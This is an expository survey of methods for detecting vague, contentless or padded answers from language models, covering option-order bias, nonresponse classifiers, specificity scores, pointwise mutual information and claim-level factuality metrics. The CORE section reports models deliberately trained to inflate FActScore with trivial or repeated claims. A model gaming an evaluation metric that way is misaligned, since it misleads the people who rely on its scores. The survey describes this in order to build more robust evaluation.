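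Those models are now old, and option order affects the best of their successors much less. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, an April 2026 paper on the US law school admission test, reports that shuffling the options changed only 0.5% to 6.2% of frontier models' answers across 1,037 questions. Small models changed 25% to 30% of their answers, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, which suggests guessing rather than a bias towards one position. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) randomised the order of five options and found that Claude chose the first 22.1% of the time in its escalation scenarios, compared with the 20% expected by chance. With 29,580 answers, that is a clear but small bias.

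Larger effects still occur in opinion questions and in smaller models. When *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the response scale for half its samples, average answers moved by about a fifth of the scale's length towards the options listed later. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that the small model Phi-3-mini, when asked what type of energy a radiator gives off, chose option A in all four orderings of the options, though the correct answer, "heat", was option A in only one. In the other three, "heat" still received between 32% and 44% of the probability, so the model had some knowledge of the answer, but its bias towards A was stronger.

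An average can hide the effect of option order on individual answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) varied the position of the "unknown" option in a test of social bias. Any one fixed order gave an overall abstention rate within 0.21 percentage points of the right one, but 7.8% of the individual questions switched between an abstention and an answer. These switches matter to anyone who counts abstentions separately from contentless answers.

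The remedy is to ask each question with the answer options in several orders. *GYROval* (2026) describes this as the only workable remedy for models accessed through an online service that returns text, and the software tool *QSTN* (2025) automates it. Reordering does not help when the wording of the right option gives it away. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that such wording often let models answer legal questions correctly without seeing the question.

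### SANDS and the detection of soft nonresponse

Survey researchers also have tools to detect soft nonresponse, which is text entered in an answer box that doesn't answer the question. The US National Center for Health Statistics built a classifier called SANDS (Semi-Automated Nonresponse Detection for Surveys) to filter it out before anyone reads the answers. *Towards High-Quality Open-Ended Data* (Smith, Cibelli Hibben and colleagues, 2023) lists four kinds: gibberish ("dfgjh"), uncertainty ("idk"), refusal ("no comment"), and other answers at "high risk" of being useless for analysis.

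Earlier detectors used lists of rules and made crude mistakes. *A Semi-Automated Nonresponse Detection for Surveys (SANDS) model for open-response data* (Cibelli Hibben, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports that one such detector missed "I dunno" and "no clue" but rejected "furloughed", a valid one-word answer. The detector also rejected a long answer about being unable to visit grandsons because it contained "I am unsure".

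SANDS is a version of BERT, a 2018 language model, that the agency trained further on about 3,000 hand-sorted answers to questions about the pandemic. It scores each new answer from 0 to 1 in every category, and researchers then review the doubtful cases.

On a question about social distancing, SANDS flagged 450 of 559 nonresponses (81%) and passed 3,876 of 4,053 valid answers (96%). It did worse on a question about why religion mattered or didn't matter to someone, where 952 of the 1,250 answers it flagged were valid.

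Of the four kinds of low-effort answer, only the high-risk kind is of much use for finding contentless answers from language models. Models seldom produce gibberish, and an open "I don't know" or a refusal counts as an abstention. However, the agency's coders agreed well on gibberish, uncertainty and refusals, but less well on whether an answer was valid or high-risk.

When people were asked what they had been thinking about in relation to social distancing, SANDS accepted "Being normal", "Recent activity" and "EVERYTHING" as valid answers, although human reviewers had not. It rejected "Safty" and "Courtesy", which the reviewers had accepted. SANDS could therefore pass a vague answer in ordinary words and fail a short or misspelt one that had some content. A language model's contentless answer is written in full, correctly spelt sentences, so it would look even more like the valid answers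 in the training data.

SANDS also scores answers without information about the question, which its developers suggest adding. Without the question, no classifier could tell that "a section of roadway fell at 11:02 a.m." gives the time of a collapse when the question asked for the cause. The method is still worth borrowing. A team could label fluent answers with the codebook, give the classifier each question with its answer, and train it to separate contentless answers from informative ones. The classifier would then need testing on subjects outside the training set, given what happened with religion.

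### Making the questions harder

Satisficing theory predicts more shortcuts on harder tasks, which evaluators can test in language models without a new measure of text. They can sort questions by difficulty, using something other than the model's own answers, such as how many people get them right, and then compare how often the model gives contentless answers or abstains at each level. In an invented example, a model gives 8 contentless answers and 4 abstentions on 100 easy questions, and 35 contentless answers and 5 abstentions on 100 hard ones. When this model lacks knowledge, it usually produces generic text instead of abstaining.

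In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) found a similar behavior in 14 models. A model asked to be brief gives an answer that it could have shortened without losing information, which they call verbosity compensation. They collected questions whose correct answers were at most three tokens long, told the models to answer as concisely as possible, and counted any longer reply as verbose. The questions came from five datasets, four of which required the model to find the answer in a long text.

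Llama 3 70b gave verbose replies least often, 13.62% of the time on average, while GPT-4o averaged 29%. The 50.40% in the paper's abstract is GPT-4o's result on a single set of questions, about books and film scripts. Zhang and colleagues scored each reply by recall, the share of the correct answer's words that it contained, and verbose replies scored 12 percentage points lower than concise ones on average. The true gap is probably wider, since a longer reply has more chances to include the right words.

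Only some of the verbose replies are contentless. The researchers sorted those that were not fully correct into five types: ambiguity, repeating the question, listing several candidates, needless detail and needless formatting. When asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 entries, one model gave the contentless reply "It is very large". But "Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds", a wrong reply to a question about who ran a sprint fastest, also counts as verbose, though its fault is false specificity.

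Longer replies were associated with greater uncertainty in the four models the researchers measured. They suggest that when uncertainty is low, one informative token is clearly the most likely way to begin, but greater uncertainty flattens the probabilities, so a safe token that repeats the question or starts a general remark can be the most likely instead. Such a token rarely completes a sentence, so the model has to keep writing.

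The study compares replies that happened to be long with replies that happened to be short, so it does not establish that difficulty causes the padding. A stronger test would keep the question the same and make only the task harder, for example by moving the relevant passage from the beginning of a long document to the middle, where models of that time had trouble using information.

Such a test is easy to misread. In *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025), models played people from different backgrounds. Their answers differed plausibly on questions of preference, but the differences collapsed on tasks from the SAT, a US college admission test. In a survey, that would look like failing to differentiate under pressure. But an exam question has one right answer, and a capable model may reach it in any role. The difficulty test therefore needs questions whose correct answers differ, and graders who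 check whether similar answers are also empty.

### Do models satisfice?

A model doesn't get bored or tire by question 60, so the motivation term in Krosnick's formula doesn't apply to it. Simon's original idea of satisficing requires only a standard for what is good enough. If raters accept bland answers, training could give a model such a standard without any feeling behind it.

Some of the evidence fits the idea that models, like survey respondents, give low-effort answers. Li's smallest model was the least stable, as expected if low ability encourages shortcuts, and labels changed most for the rarest type of paper. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study padded their answers when they were unsure. But much of this would also follow from any explanation in which weaker models do worse at harder tasks, including that they simply don't know the answer.

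Other results count against the analogy. Tjuatja and colleagues found that models were *less* likely to shift significantly when they had been uncertain to begin with, whereas people with weak opinions should be the easiest to sway by wording. Chat models trained with RLHF were less sensitive than versions without it to the wording that sways people, and more sensitive to typos. The tendency to choose the option labelled A, wherever it appears, has no obvious human counterpart. The explanation can also be circular, as Roberts and colleagues found in research on people, because satisficing can't explain a model's vague answers if those answers are the only evidence that it satisfices.

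Comparing answers across questions, shuffling options and raising the difficulty all show how a model behaves, whatever the cause. Calling that behavior "satisficing" requires evidence that the model could have done better, and one way to get it is to ask again. After the "interplay" answer about the bridge collapse, a researcher can ask the model to name the physical mechanism. If it now describes torsional flutter, it had the information but gave a weaker answer the first time. If it produces another general paragraph, it may lack the information. If it confidently gives resonance as the cause, the follow-up has produced a wrong answer instead of a contentless one.

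## Measuring how generic or specific the wording is

A follow-up question can show whether a model held back what it knew, but every answer then needs a new exchange and someone to read the reply. A team with thousands of answers needs a score that a program can compute from the answer alone, or from the answer and its question. The features that Shaib and colleagues tried barely predicted their editors' verdicts, so any such score needs testing first on simple cases, such as the answers about the bridge, where most of these scores fail.

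### Dull replies in early chatbots

Researchers took up this problem when the first neural chatbots gave boring replies. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained networks to reply to film dialogue and to Twitter messages. When asked "How old are you?", the film model ranked "I don't know" first among its candidate replies and "Twenty-five" lower. Four stock phrases made up 32% of its replies, although only 0.45% of the sentences in its training data contained "I don't know".

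The model output the most probable reply to the message. "I don't know" is an acceptable reply to almost anything, so its probability is never very low, while the probability of a sensible reply to a question about age is split among dozens of numbers.

To measure the dullness, Li and colleagues counted how many different words and word pairs the replies contained:

distinct-n = number of different n-word sequences / total number of words

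On a single answer this gives the wrong result. All 12 words of the interplay answer are different, so its distinct-1 is 1.00. The full flutter answer has 30 different words out of 39 and scores 0.77, mainly because it mentions the wind and the deck repeatedly.

The measure makes more sense for a pool of answers. Suppose a model also attributes a bank failure to "a complex interplay of financial and regulatory factors" and a poor harvest to "a complex interplay of climatic and agricultural factors", with the rest of each sentence unchanged. The three answers have 37 words in total but only 19 different words, so distinct-1 falls to 0.51. It would also fall for an informative model, because all writing repeats words like "the" and "of", but it would fall more slowly. Two pools are comparable only if their answers are to the same questions and they have about the same number of words.

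More varied wording does not always mean more specific replies. On Twitter, an older machine-translation system had a distinct-1 of 0.098, while Li and colleagues' best model had 0.051. Judges who compared replies to 1,000 messages were told to favour the more specific reply, and they preferred the newer model.

### Rare words and idea density

Inverse document frequency (IDF) gives a word a higher score the fewer documents contain it:

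IDF(word) = log₁₀(documents in the collection / documents containing the word)

The counts below are made up, for a collection of a million documents.

| Documents containing the word | IDF | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | complex, factors, set, broke |
| 10,000 | 2 | collapse, resulted, engineering, environmental, wind, deck, twisted |
| 1,000 | 3 | interplay, flutter, exemplified |
| 100 | 4 | multifactorial, interdependence |
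| 10 | 5 | torsional, sociotechnical |

Propositional idea density is the number of statements per word in a text. A common shortcut is to count the verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions, each of which usually adds a statement, and divide by the number of words. The next table gives distinct-1, average IDF and idea density for four answers. The IDF column leaves out words such as "the" and "until", and the idea density column counts "set off" as one verb.

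| Answer | Distinct-1 | Average IDF | Idea density |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The collapse resulted from a complex interplay of engineering and environmental factors" | 1.00 | 1.86 | 0.50 |
| "The collapse exemplified multifactorial sociotechnical interdependence" | 1.00 | 3.60 | 0.50 |
| "The wind set off torsional flutter" | 1.00 | 2.75 | 0.33 |
| "The deck twisted in the wind until it broke" | 0.89 | 1.75 | 0.44 |

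The jargon answer is as empty as the interplay answer, but it ranks first or joint first in every column. The plain answer about the twisting deck is correct and easy to understand, but it has the lowest distinct-1 and IDF. Idea density also ranks both empty answers above both informative ones, because it counts statements whether or not they give any information about the bridge.

### Scoring open answers in a survey

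Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, used word rarity on survey answers. They had 582 video-game players watch two trailers and describe their reactions, 282 of them in conversation with a chatbot and 300 on an ordinary web form. For each person, they added up the rarity of every word, using frequencies averaged over four collections of English text:

informativeness = Σ log₂(1 / frequency of the word)

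The chatbot group averaged 283 bits, 39% more than the web-form group's 204. But the chatbot group also wrote more, averaging 90 words against 64. That is 3.1 bits per word for the chatbot and 3.2 for the form, so by this measure the chatbot group gave more information only because it wrote more. Across all participants, informativeness had a correlation of 0.84 with length. Writing the interplay answer twice would double its score. Few crude predictors of specificity do better than length, and *PROMPT2BOX* (2026) uses it as the baseline when estimating how specific a prompt is.

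Xiao and colleagues used both the formula and hand scoring. Two researchers scored 5,238 answers on three scales and reached an agreement of at least 0.80 on each set (by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect).

| Score | Specificity | Relevance | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Generic description only | Unrelated to the question | Illegible |
| 1 | Specific concepts | Somewhat relevant | Incomplete sentences |
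| 2 | Specific concepts with detailed examples | Answers the question directly | Clearly expressed |

The researchers multiplied the three scores for each answer, then added up the results for each person. The chatbot group averaged 27.3 and the web-form group 21.7, so the chatbot probably drew out better answers as well as longer ones. Multiplying suits contentless answers because a zero for specificity makes the whole score zero, however clear and grammatical the answer is. The researchers' example of generic description, "I love it, it looks interesting", scores zero, and the interplay answer would too.

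The scales come from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules that speakers in a cooperative conversation should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Xiao and colleagues left out truthfulness because they had no way to check it. Leaving it out does little harm in a survey of opinions, but on the bridge question the wrong answer, resonance, could earn the full 8 points, while the correct answer, "Torsional flutter", would get 2 because it is a fragment with no examples. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*, a 2025 study of interview probes, scores answers on the same four qualities of informativeness, specificity, relevance and clarity.

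### Surprisal

Word rarity ignores context. Surprisal takes it into account by using a language model's own predictions:

surprisal of a token = −ln p(token | everything before it)

Surprisal is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of one in fifty has a surprisal of 3.91 nats. The average surprisal of an answer's tokens gives a score for the whole answer, and e raised to that average is its perplexity. *DETAIL Matters* (2025) treats perplexity as a measure of how specific a prompt is, with low values for generic wording. Perplexity fell at each step as the paper's rewriting procedure made prompts vaguer.

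A specific answer can look generic if the scoring model has already learned it. Suppose the sentence "The bridge fell because of" could end with "torsional flutter" or "various factors", with probabilities made up for the example. A model that has never learned about the bridge gives "torsional" a probability of 0.02 and then "flutter" 0.9, for an average surprisal of 2.01 nats. It gives "various" 0.1 and then "factors" 0.6, for an average of 1.41, so the vague ending correctly looks more generic. A model that has learned why the bridge fell might give "torsional" 0.5 and "flutter" 0.95, for an average of 0.37, and "various" 0.05 and "factors" 0.6, for an average of 1.75, which makes the specific ending look more generic.

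*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) compares the surprisal of correct generic completions with that of wrong specific ones. Smaller models assigned lower surprisal to the generic completions, but larger models assigned lower surprisal to the specific ones. The paper suggests that online text such as news and encyclopaedia articles is usually specific, so a model that has learned it well gives detailed wording a higher probability. Low surprisal shows only that the wording is probable under a particular model.

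### Using the question

An answer that suits any question gains little from the one it happens to follow. Li and colleagues turned this idea into a formula when they looked for a cure for dull replies:

gain = ln p(answer | question) − ln p(answer)

The gain, or pointwise mutual information, is how much more probable the answer becomes when a model is given the question. The numbers in this example are invented.

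| Answer | ln p(answer) | ln p(answer, given the question) | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interplay | −30 | −28 | 2 |
| Flutter | −85 | −60 | 25 |

The question makes the interplay answer about seven times as likely and the flutter answer about 72 billion times as likely. Even so, the interplay answer is still more probable given the question, with a log probability of −28 compared with −60. This is why a chatbot that picks the most probable reply will pick something dull. The comparison is fairest between answers of similar length, because the probability of a long answer can rise more than that of a short one.

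When Li and colleagues chose replies by a version of this formula, distinct-1 on the film data rose from 0.0056 to 0.0184. The subtraction also penalised fluent sentences, because ordinary good English is probable even when no question is given, so some replies were ungrammatical. To address this, they applied the penalty only to the first few words.

To calculate the gain, a researcher needs a model whose token probabilities are available, and should use the same model to score every answer. The second term is hard to calculate reliably because a model's predictions without a question depend heavily on how the prompt begins. *PMIScore* (Guo, Huang and Kong, 2026) avoids calculating it by training a small network to distinguish real pairs of context and reply from mismatched ones, using a training objective whose ideal solution is the gain. A reply that would suit any context should score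 about zero, and one that the context makes less likely should score below zero. On 375 English exchanges, the network's scores followed people's ratings of relevance more closely than those of four other methods.

A reply that merely copies the context can still score high, although Guo and colleagues expect it to score low because it adds nothing new. For example, "The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed because of the causes of its collapse" explains nothing, but it is far more likely after a question about the bridge than anywhere else, so its gain is large. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, met a similar problem with reviews of scientific papers. They scored a review by how much it helped a model predict another reviewer's comments, and a review could do well by repeating the paper's topic. They fixed this by showing the model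 the paper's abstract in both terms of the subtraction, so that anything repeated from the abstract added nothing to the score. For short answers, it is simpler to delete the words copied from the question before scoring.

A correct answer can also have a small gain. "Yes" fully answers "Was it a suspension bridge?", but it could answer thousands of other questions. The measure is for open questions that call for an explanation.

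### Can a judge match the answer to its question?

A simpler version of the test needs no token probabilities. A person or an AI judge reads an answer, with the copied words removed, and picks out which of several questions it belongs to. Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, show why this works. If the wrong options are a random sample, an ideal judge's probability for each option is

P(option i | answer) = e^(gain for option i) / sum of e^(gain) over all options

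so the judge's choice recovers the gain, up to a constant that is the same for every option in the set.

The result depends heavily on which other questions the judge can choose from. With five questions and the invented gains above, the judge will match the flutter answer to the bridge question almost every time. If the other four questions are about cookery and the interplay answer gains nothing from them, a judge should give its true question a probability of 65%, which makes an empty answer look fairly specific. If the other four also ask why something failed, and the answer gains 1.8 nats from each, the probability drops to 23%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

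Good wrong options for the bridge question would therefore ask why other bridges fell. A judge could still link the answer about the section of roadway falling at 11:02 a.m. to Tacoma, because it mentions Puget Sound. Adding other questions about the same bridge, such as when the roadway fell, would catch this answer. A correct answer can fail if the cause it gives is common. For example, "it was carrying too much weight" would fail if several of the bridges had been overloaded.

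Woodrow and Piech tried matching on summaries of 100 programming students. An expert teacher wrote each summary from four snapshots of the student's code. Claude Sonnet 4 read a summary and estimated the probability that each of several pieces of code was that student's work. The expert's summary scored higher than a generic one, which could have described any student, in 88.0% of comparisons, and in 73.5% when the code came from a later attempt that the teacher had not seen. These figures fell to 80.7% and 65.0% without the option "other", for code not on the list.

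They also ran the likelihood measure from Xu and colleagues' study, using a model with 8 billion parameters. It scored the expert's summary higher than the generic text in only 27.3% of comparisons. A sound formula can still give poor results when the model estimates the probabilities badly. The matching test looks like the safer choice, though 100 students on one course is a small trial.

### Descriptions that would fit any model

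Swapping the subject of a question can also reveal generic answers, including some that sound specific. Blandfort and Pawar (*Strangers to Themselves*, September 2026) used this method on what models say about their own behaviour. They tested 12 models on nine behavioural evaluations, counting a model run with and without reasoning as two. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, with a separate rate for each of a range of exam subjects. They then asked the model to predict its own rate for each subject, and checked whether it predicted higher rates in subjects where the measured rates were higher.

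| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked the same about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, shown the questions | 0.35 |
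| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's description of itself predicted its behaviour no better than its description of AI in general, and other models' self-descriptions predicted its behaviour better than its own did. Blandfort and Pawar also found that a model's predictions correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models, so a judge would have very little evidence for matching these self-descriptions to the models that wrote them. The larger frontier models did not do significantly better.

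These results depend on the models behaving differently from one another. On a test of plain ability, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, so there was almost nothing for it to know about itself. On some tests of how well agents kept to a policy, the share was about 97%, but the self-descriptions still did poorly. First-person wording did change the level of the predictions. For harmful behaviours, models working from a description predicted rates for themselves that were 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than for AI agents in general.

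Blandfort and Pawar compared answers with behaviour and did not analyse the wording. If a model predicts that it will give way "on 8% of law questions", every measure of wording would rate the prediction as specific because the number is precise. But if the model would predict the same number for any other model, the prediction gives no information about that model in particular.

### Asking a judge how specific an answer is

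An AI judge can also score specificity directly. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) used GPT-4o to score arguments that smaller models wrote about moral dilemmas and social questions. GPT-4o treated each argument as a tree, with the main claim at the root and more specific supporting points branching off it. The score was the length of the longest path from the root to a tip. In the flutter answer, the claim that wind destroyed the bridge leads to the twisting deck, then to the deck's lack of stiffness, and then to its shallow, narrow shape, which makes a path of three steps. The interplay answer has no supporting points, so it would score zero.

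Measuring depth suits explanations better than counting rare words, but a writer can add depth without adding anything useful. Nair and Wang found that arguments for values a model cared less about tended to score as more specific. Some of these arguments included counter-arguments for the values the model preferred, and the extra material lengthened the path. An answer could similarly score well by discussing at length why people once believed in resonance, without getting to flutter. Nair and Wang also warn that relying on GPT-4o alone may have inflated the scores.

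Language models can disagree widely about how specific a text is, even when the measure is a simple count. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score 1,946 earnings calls, in which managers answer analysts' questions. For one measure, the models counted seven kinds of specific item, including names, dates and sums of money, and divided the total by the number of words. Their rankings of the calls had an average correlation of only 0.23, the lowest of 13 measures. The median count was 12 for OpenAI's model and 100 for Google's. The models also misjudged the length of the texts, with some estimating about a tenth of the true word count and one more than double. When the researchers substituted the true word counts, the correlation rose to 0.47.

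These were inexpensive models from late 2025, and newer ones disagreed less, though a substantial gap remained. It still makes sense to have a judge list the specific items and ordinary software count them. But counting them wouldn't show which answer about the bridge is better, because the flutter answer contains no names, dates or sums of money, while the irrelevant answer about the roadway mentions Puget Sound.

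Language model judges can also give higher scores to less informative text. Xu and colleagues replaced human reviews of 300 papers with reviews that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts alone. A GPT-4o judge scored the replacements 0.72 standard deviations higher, while the likelihood measure that discounts the abstract scored them 0.57 lower. Adding the same meaningless sentences to every review raised the judge's scores slightly, by 0.11.

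### Screening answers and comparing models

Nearly all of these measures fail to detect invented detail. The made-up answer "A corroded bolt from the Halvorsen foundry snapped in the north tower at 10:47 a.m." has rare words, a name and an exact time, and a judge would easily match it to a question about why a bridge fell. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) argues that researchers often treat specificity as good in itself and overlook how it can reduce correctness. In the paper's method, a model replaces low-confidence details with more general statements, which should make the text more reliable but would lower most specificity scores. Specificity scores therefore always need a separate accuracy check.

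With that check in place, some of the measures can help pick out individual answers for a person to read, and some can help compare models over many answers.

| Measure | Screening single answers | Comparing models |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | No | Yes, on the same questions and with equal word totals |
| Word rarity and idea density | No | Only to describe style |
| Surprisal | No | No |
| Gain from the question | Yes, for open questions | Yes, with one scoring model throughout |
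| Matching answers to questions | Yes | Yes, as the share matched correctly |
| A judge's specificity score | Yes, with a person checking | For rankings, averaged over several judges |

The matching test is the best starting point for screening because it works with any judge and its mistakes are easy to inspect. A team can label a few hundred answers with the codebook, then set the cut-off so that the test catches most of the contentless ones, accepting some false alarms. The team should also read a random sample of the answers that pass to estimate how many contentless ones the test misses.

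Comparing models is easier in one respect, because errors that affect every model equally cancel out. Averaging over judges also helps, but it improves rankings more than absolute scores. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's study, the average of all seven judges ranked texts reliably on ten of the 13 measures, by a conventional standard of 0.80, but gave reliable absolute scores on only five. A team could use such an average to report that one model is vaguer than another, but not that 12% of a model's answers are contentless.

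## Measuring how much an answer tells the person who asked

A grader can count rare words or score surprisal without knowing the subject, but judging how much an answer tells the asker requires outside evidence, such as a reference answer, search results or a reader's attempt to use the answer. Researchers built many of these methods to catch false statements and added measures of content later.

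### True answers that say nothing

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" every time would be perfectly truthful. Lin et al. therefore scored informativeness separately, by whether an answer reduced the uncertainty the question raised.

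The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, so nearly two-thirds of its truthful answers were uninformative. A human participant was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%. Changing the prompt affected how often GPT-3 was truthful but not how often it was both truthful and informative, so the more cautious prompts must mostly have replaced false answers with uninformative ones.

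When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied "You smash a mirror", and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Larger models were generally less truthful and more informative. Those models are long obsolete, but truthfulness and informativeness should still be scored separately, because a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

The informativeness score was lenient, though. Lin and colleagues also describe an informative answer as one that is "potentially relevant to the question", and the interplay answer would probably pass that test.

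### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A longer answer usually mixes true and false statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split each answer into short claims that contain one piece of information each, and checked every claim against a trusted source:

precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer

Min and colleagues tested the formula on biographies of 183 people, checking the claims against Wikipedia. ChatGPT made about 35 claims per biography and scored 58.3%. It declined to answer 14.2% of the time, and the formula excludes those cases. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, declined only 0.5% of the time and scored 42.5%. Min and colleagues presume that declining helped ChatGPT's score. They acknowledge that a model can raise its precision by stating fewer facts, and that the formula gives every claim equal weight.

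FActScore and SAFE, a 2024 metric that checks claims against search results, both split everything in an answer into claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE's lists included "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". Their own method, VeriScore, extracts only claims about a particular event or state that outside evidence could confirm, and ignores advice, opinions and fiction. It then searches Google for each claim, and a language model decides whether the results support it. Three raters compared the lists of claims from SAFE and VeriScore, and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments.

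Dropping statements that nobody can check removes some padding, and some vague claims then fail when the rest are compared with search results. When people checked 320 of VeriScore's claims by hand, the search results supported 55% and contradicted only 3%. Most of the others were inconclusive, sometimes because the claim was too general, such as one that "a systematic review" appeared in a certain journal, without saying which review. VeriScore counts inconclusive claims as unsupported, so this vagueness lowers the score. The interplay answer would probably still count as supported, because almost any account of the collapse supports it.

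Later work has mostly improved the tools for extracting and checking claims. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version of VeriScore. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025) checks each claim together with its context, while *TriQua* (2026) keeps a claim's qualifiers attached to it instead of making each one a separate claim. Language models now make few mistakes when they split an answer into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found that one misrepresented the original answer and that three other claims had been missed.

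Precision is a ratio of claim counts, so it depends on how finely a method splits an answer. SAFE extracted four overlapping claims from one remark about Longwood House, starting with "Longwood House is a place" and ending with the claim that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. The three easy claims can reduce the effect of the doubtful one on the score.

### Setting a target number of claims

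SAFE and VeriScore try to discourage very short answers by adding a measure of recall:

recall = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. If an answer has no supported claims, F1@K is 0. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims per answer across all the tested models, for questions of the same kind.

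The table applies the formula to four invented answers about the bridge. The trivial claims include "the bridge was a structure" and "it stood outdoors".

| Answer | True claims / all claims | Precision | F1@K with K = 8 | F1@K with K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four trivial claims | 4 / 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| A detailed explanation with two errors | 8 / 10 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Eight trivial claims | 8 / 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
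| "Torsional flutter brought it down" | 1 / 1 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

Precision alone ranks the four trivial claims higher than the detailed explanation. With K = 8, the trivial claims have a recall of only 0.5, so the detailed explanation ranks higher. But a model can still get a perfect score by adding four more trivial claims, and the short answer that names the cause ranks last.

If most of the tested models are vague, as in the last column, the median falls, K falls with it, and the four trivial claims again rank above the detailed explanation. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object to making K depend on the models' own behaviour, because the number of facts a good answer needs depends on the question and on how much detail the asker wants.

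*Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses F1@K and treats its recall term as a measure of helpfulness. It sets K to the median number of *supported* claims, so the target is lower when models make many errors. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. A team that uses F1@K should fix K in advance, preferably from answers that people wrote to the same questions.

### Discounting the obvious

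In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed how easily a model can exploit precision. A biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times gets a perfect precision score. The researchers trained two models to write biographies full of obvious statements, and two more to repeat easy facts. In each pair, one model started from Mistral 7B and the other from GPT-2, a 2019 model that contains very little information about most people.

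| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat itself | 35.4% | 5.4% |

By the ordinary score, GPT-2 could beat a much better model just by stating the obvious. With Core, it scored almost nothing.

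Core runs after an answer has been split into claims and before anyone checks them. It needs a list of statements that are true of nearly everything in the subject area, such as "this person exists" and "this person is famous". A small language model estimates how likely each claim is, given each statement on the list, and the highest of these probabilities sets the claim's weight:

weight = −ln(highest probability of the claim, given a statement on the list)

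Suppose the list for the bridge question contains "the bridge was a structure" and "the bridge collapsed". If "it stood outdoors" has a probability of 0.98 and "its deck twisted" has a probability of 0.05, their weights are 0.02 and 3.00.

Core then selects claims so that none implies another and their total weight is as large as possible. It drops "Michael Collins was a pilot" if the set already contains the claim that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11. It also drops claims that follow from the list itself, and only the remaining claims are fact-checked. The ban on overlap also penalizes an answer that covers every possibility. An answer that says a coin lands both heads and tails would score 50% if each half counted separately, but Core keeps the combined claim, which is false, and scores the answer 0.

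For question answering, the list should contain whatever the question implies, which graders already write down in the first step of the codebook. This would remove all eight trivial claims about the bridge. An answer with no claims left should score 0, because leaving it out of the average would hide the answers the team wants to find.

Core would still give a high weight to "A section of roadway fell at 11:02 a.m.", because nobody could guess that from the question. Jiang and colleagues offer an optional relevance check that sets a sentence's weight to 0 if it is off topic. The time of the fall is relevant to the bridge, so the check would help here only if it tested for relevance to the *cause*.

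### Checking for the main point

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested how these scores change when the main point is missing. They had GPT-4o write a paragraph in answer to each of 6,733 questions. They then had a model make two altered copies of each answer, one without the most important information and one with that information made false. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, the first copy is fluent and on topic but nearly contentless, because it still describes him as a respected warrior and a symbol of defiance but no longer mentions the Apache.

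Their reference lists consist of "nuggets", pieces of information that help answer a question. GPT-4o extracted the nuggets from source documents and marked some of them as vital. The results below are for questions with a single right answer.

| Measure | Original | Main point removed | Main point falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision, vital claims only | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
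| Recall, all nuggets | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Recall, vital nuggets only | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

Removing the main point left both kinds of precision almost unchanged, because precision covers only the claims an answer makes. Recall of the vital nuggets fell by almost half. Some of that fall may be due to length, since the shortened answers contained about a quarter fewer claims. Recall of vital nuggets fell less, from 40.9% to 29.9%, on open-ended requests such as a short biography, where it is harder to say which facts the answer must include.

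Coverage of vital nuggets works better as an average than as a pass mark. Requiring every vital nugget would fail 54% of even the original answers to the single-answer questions. Some of these failures would probably be due to flaws in the lists, because a model chose the nuggets and decided which were vital.

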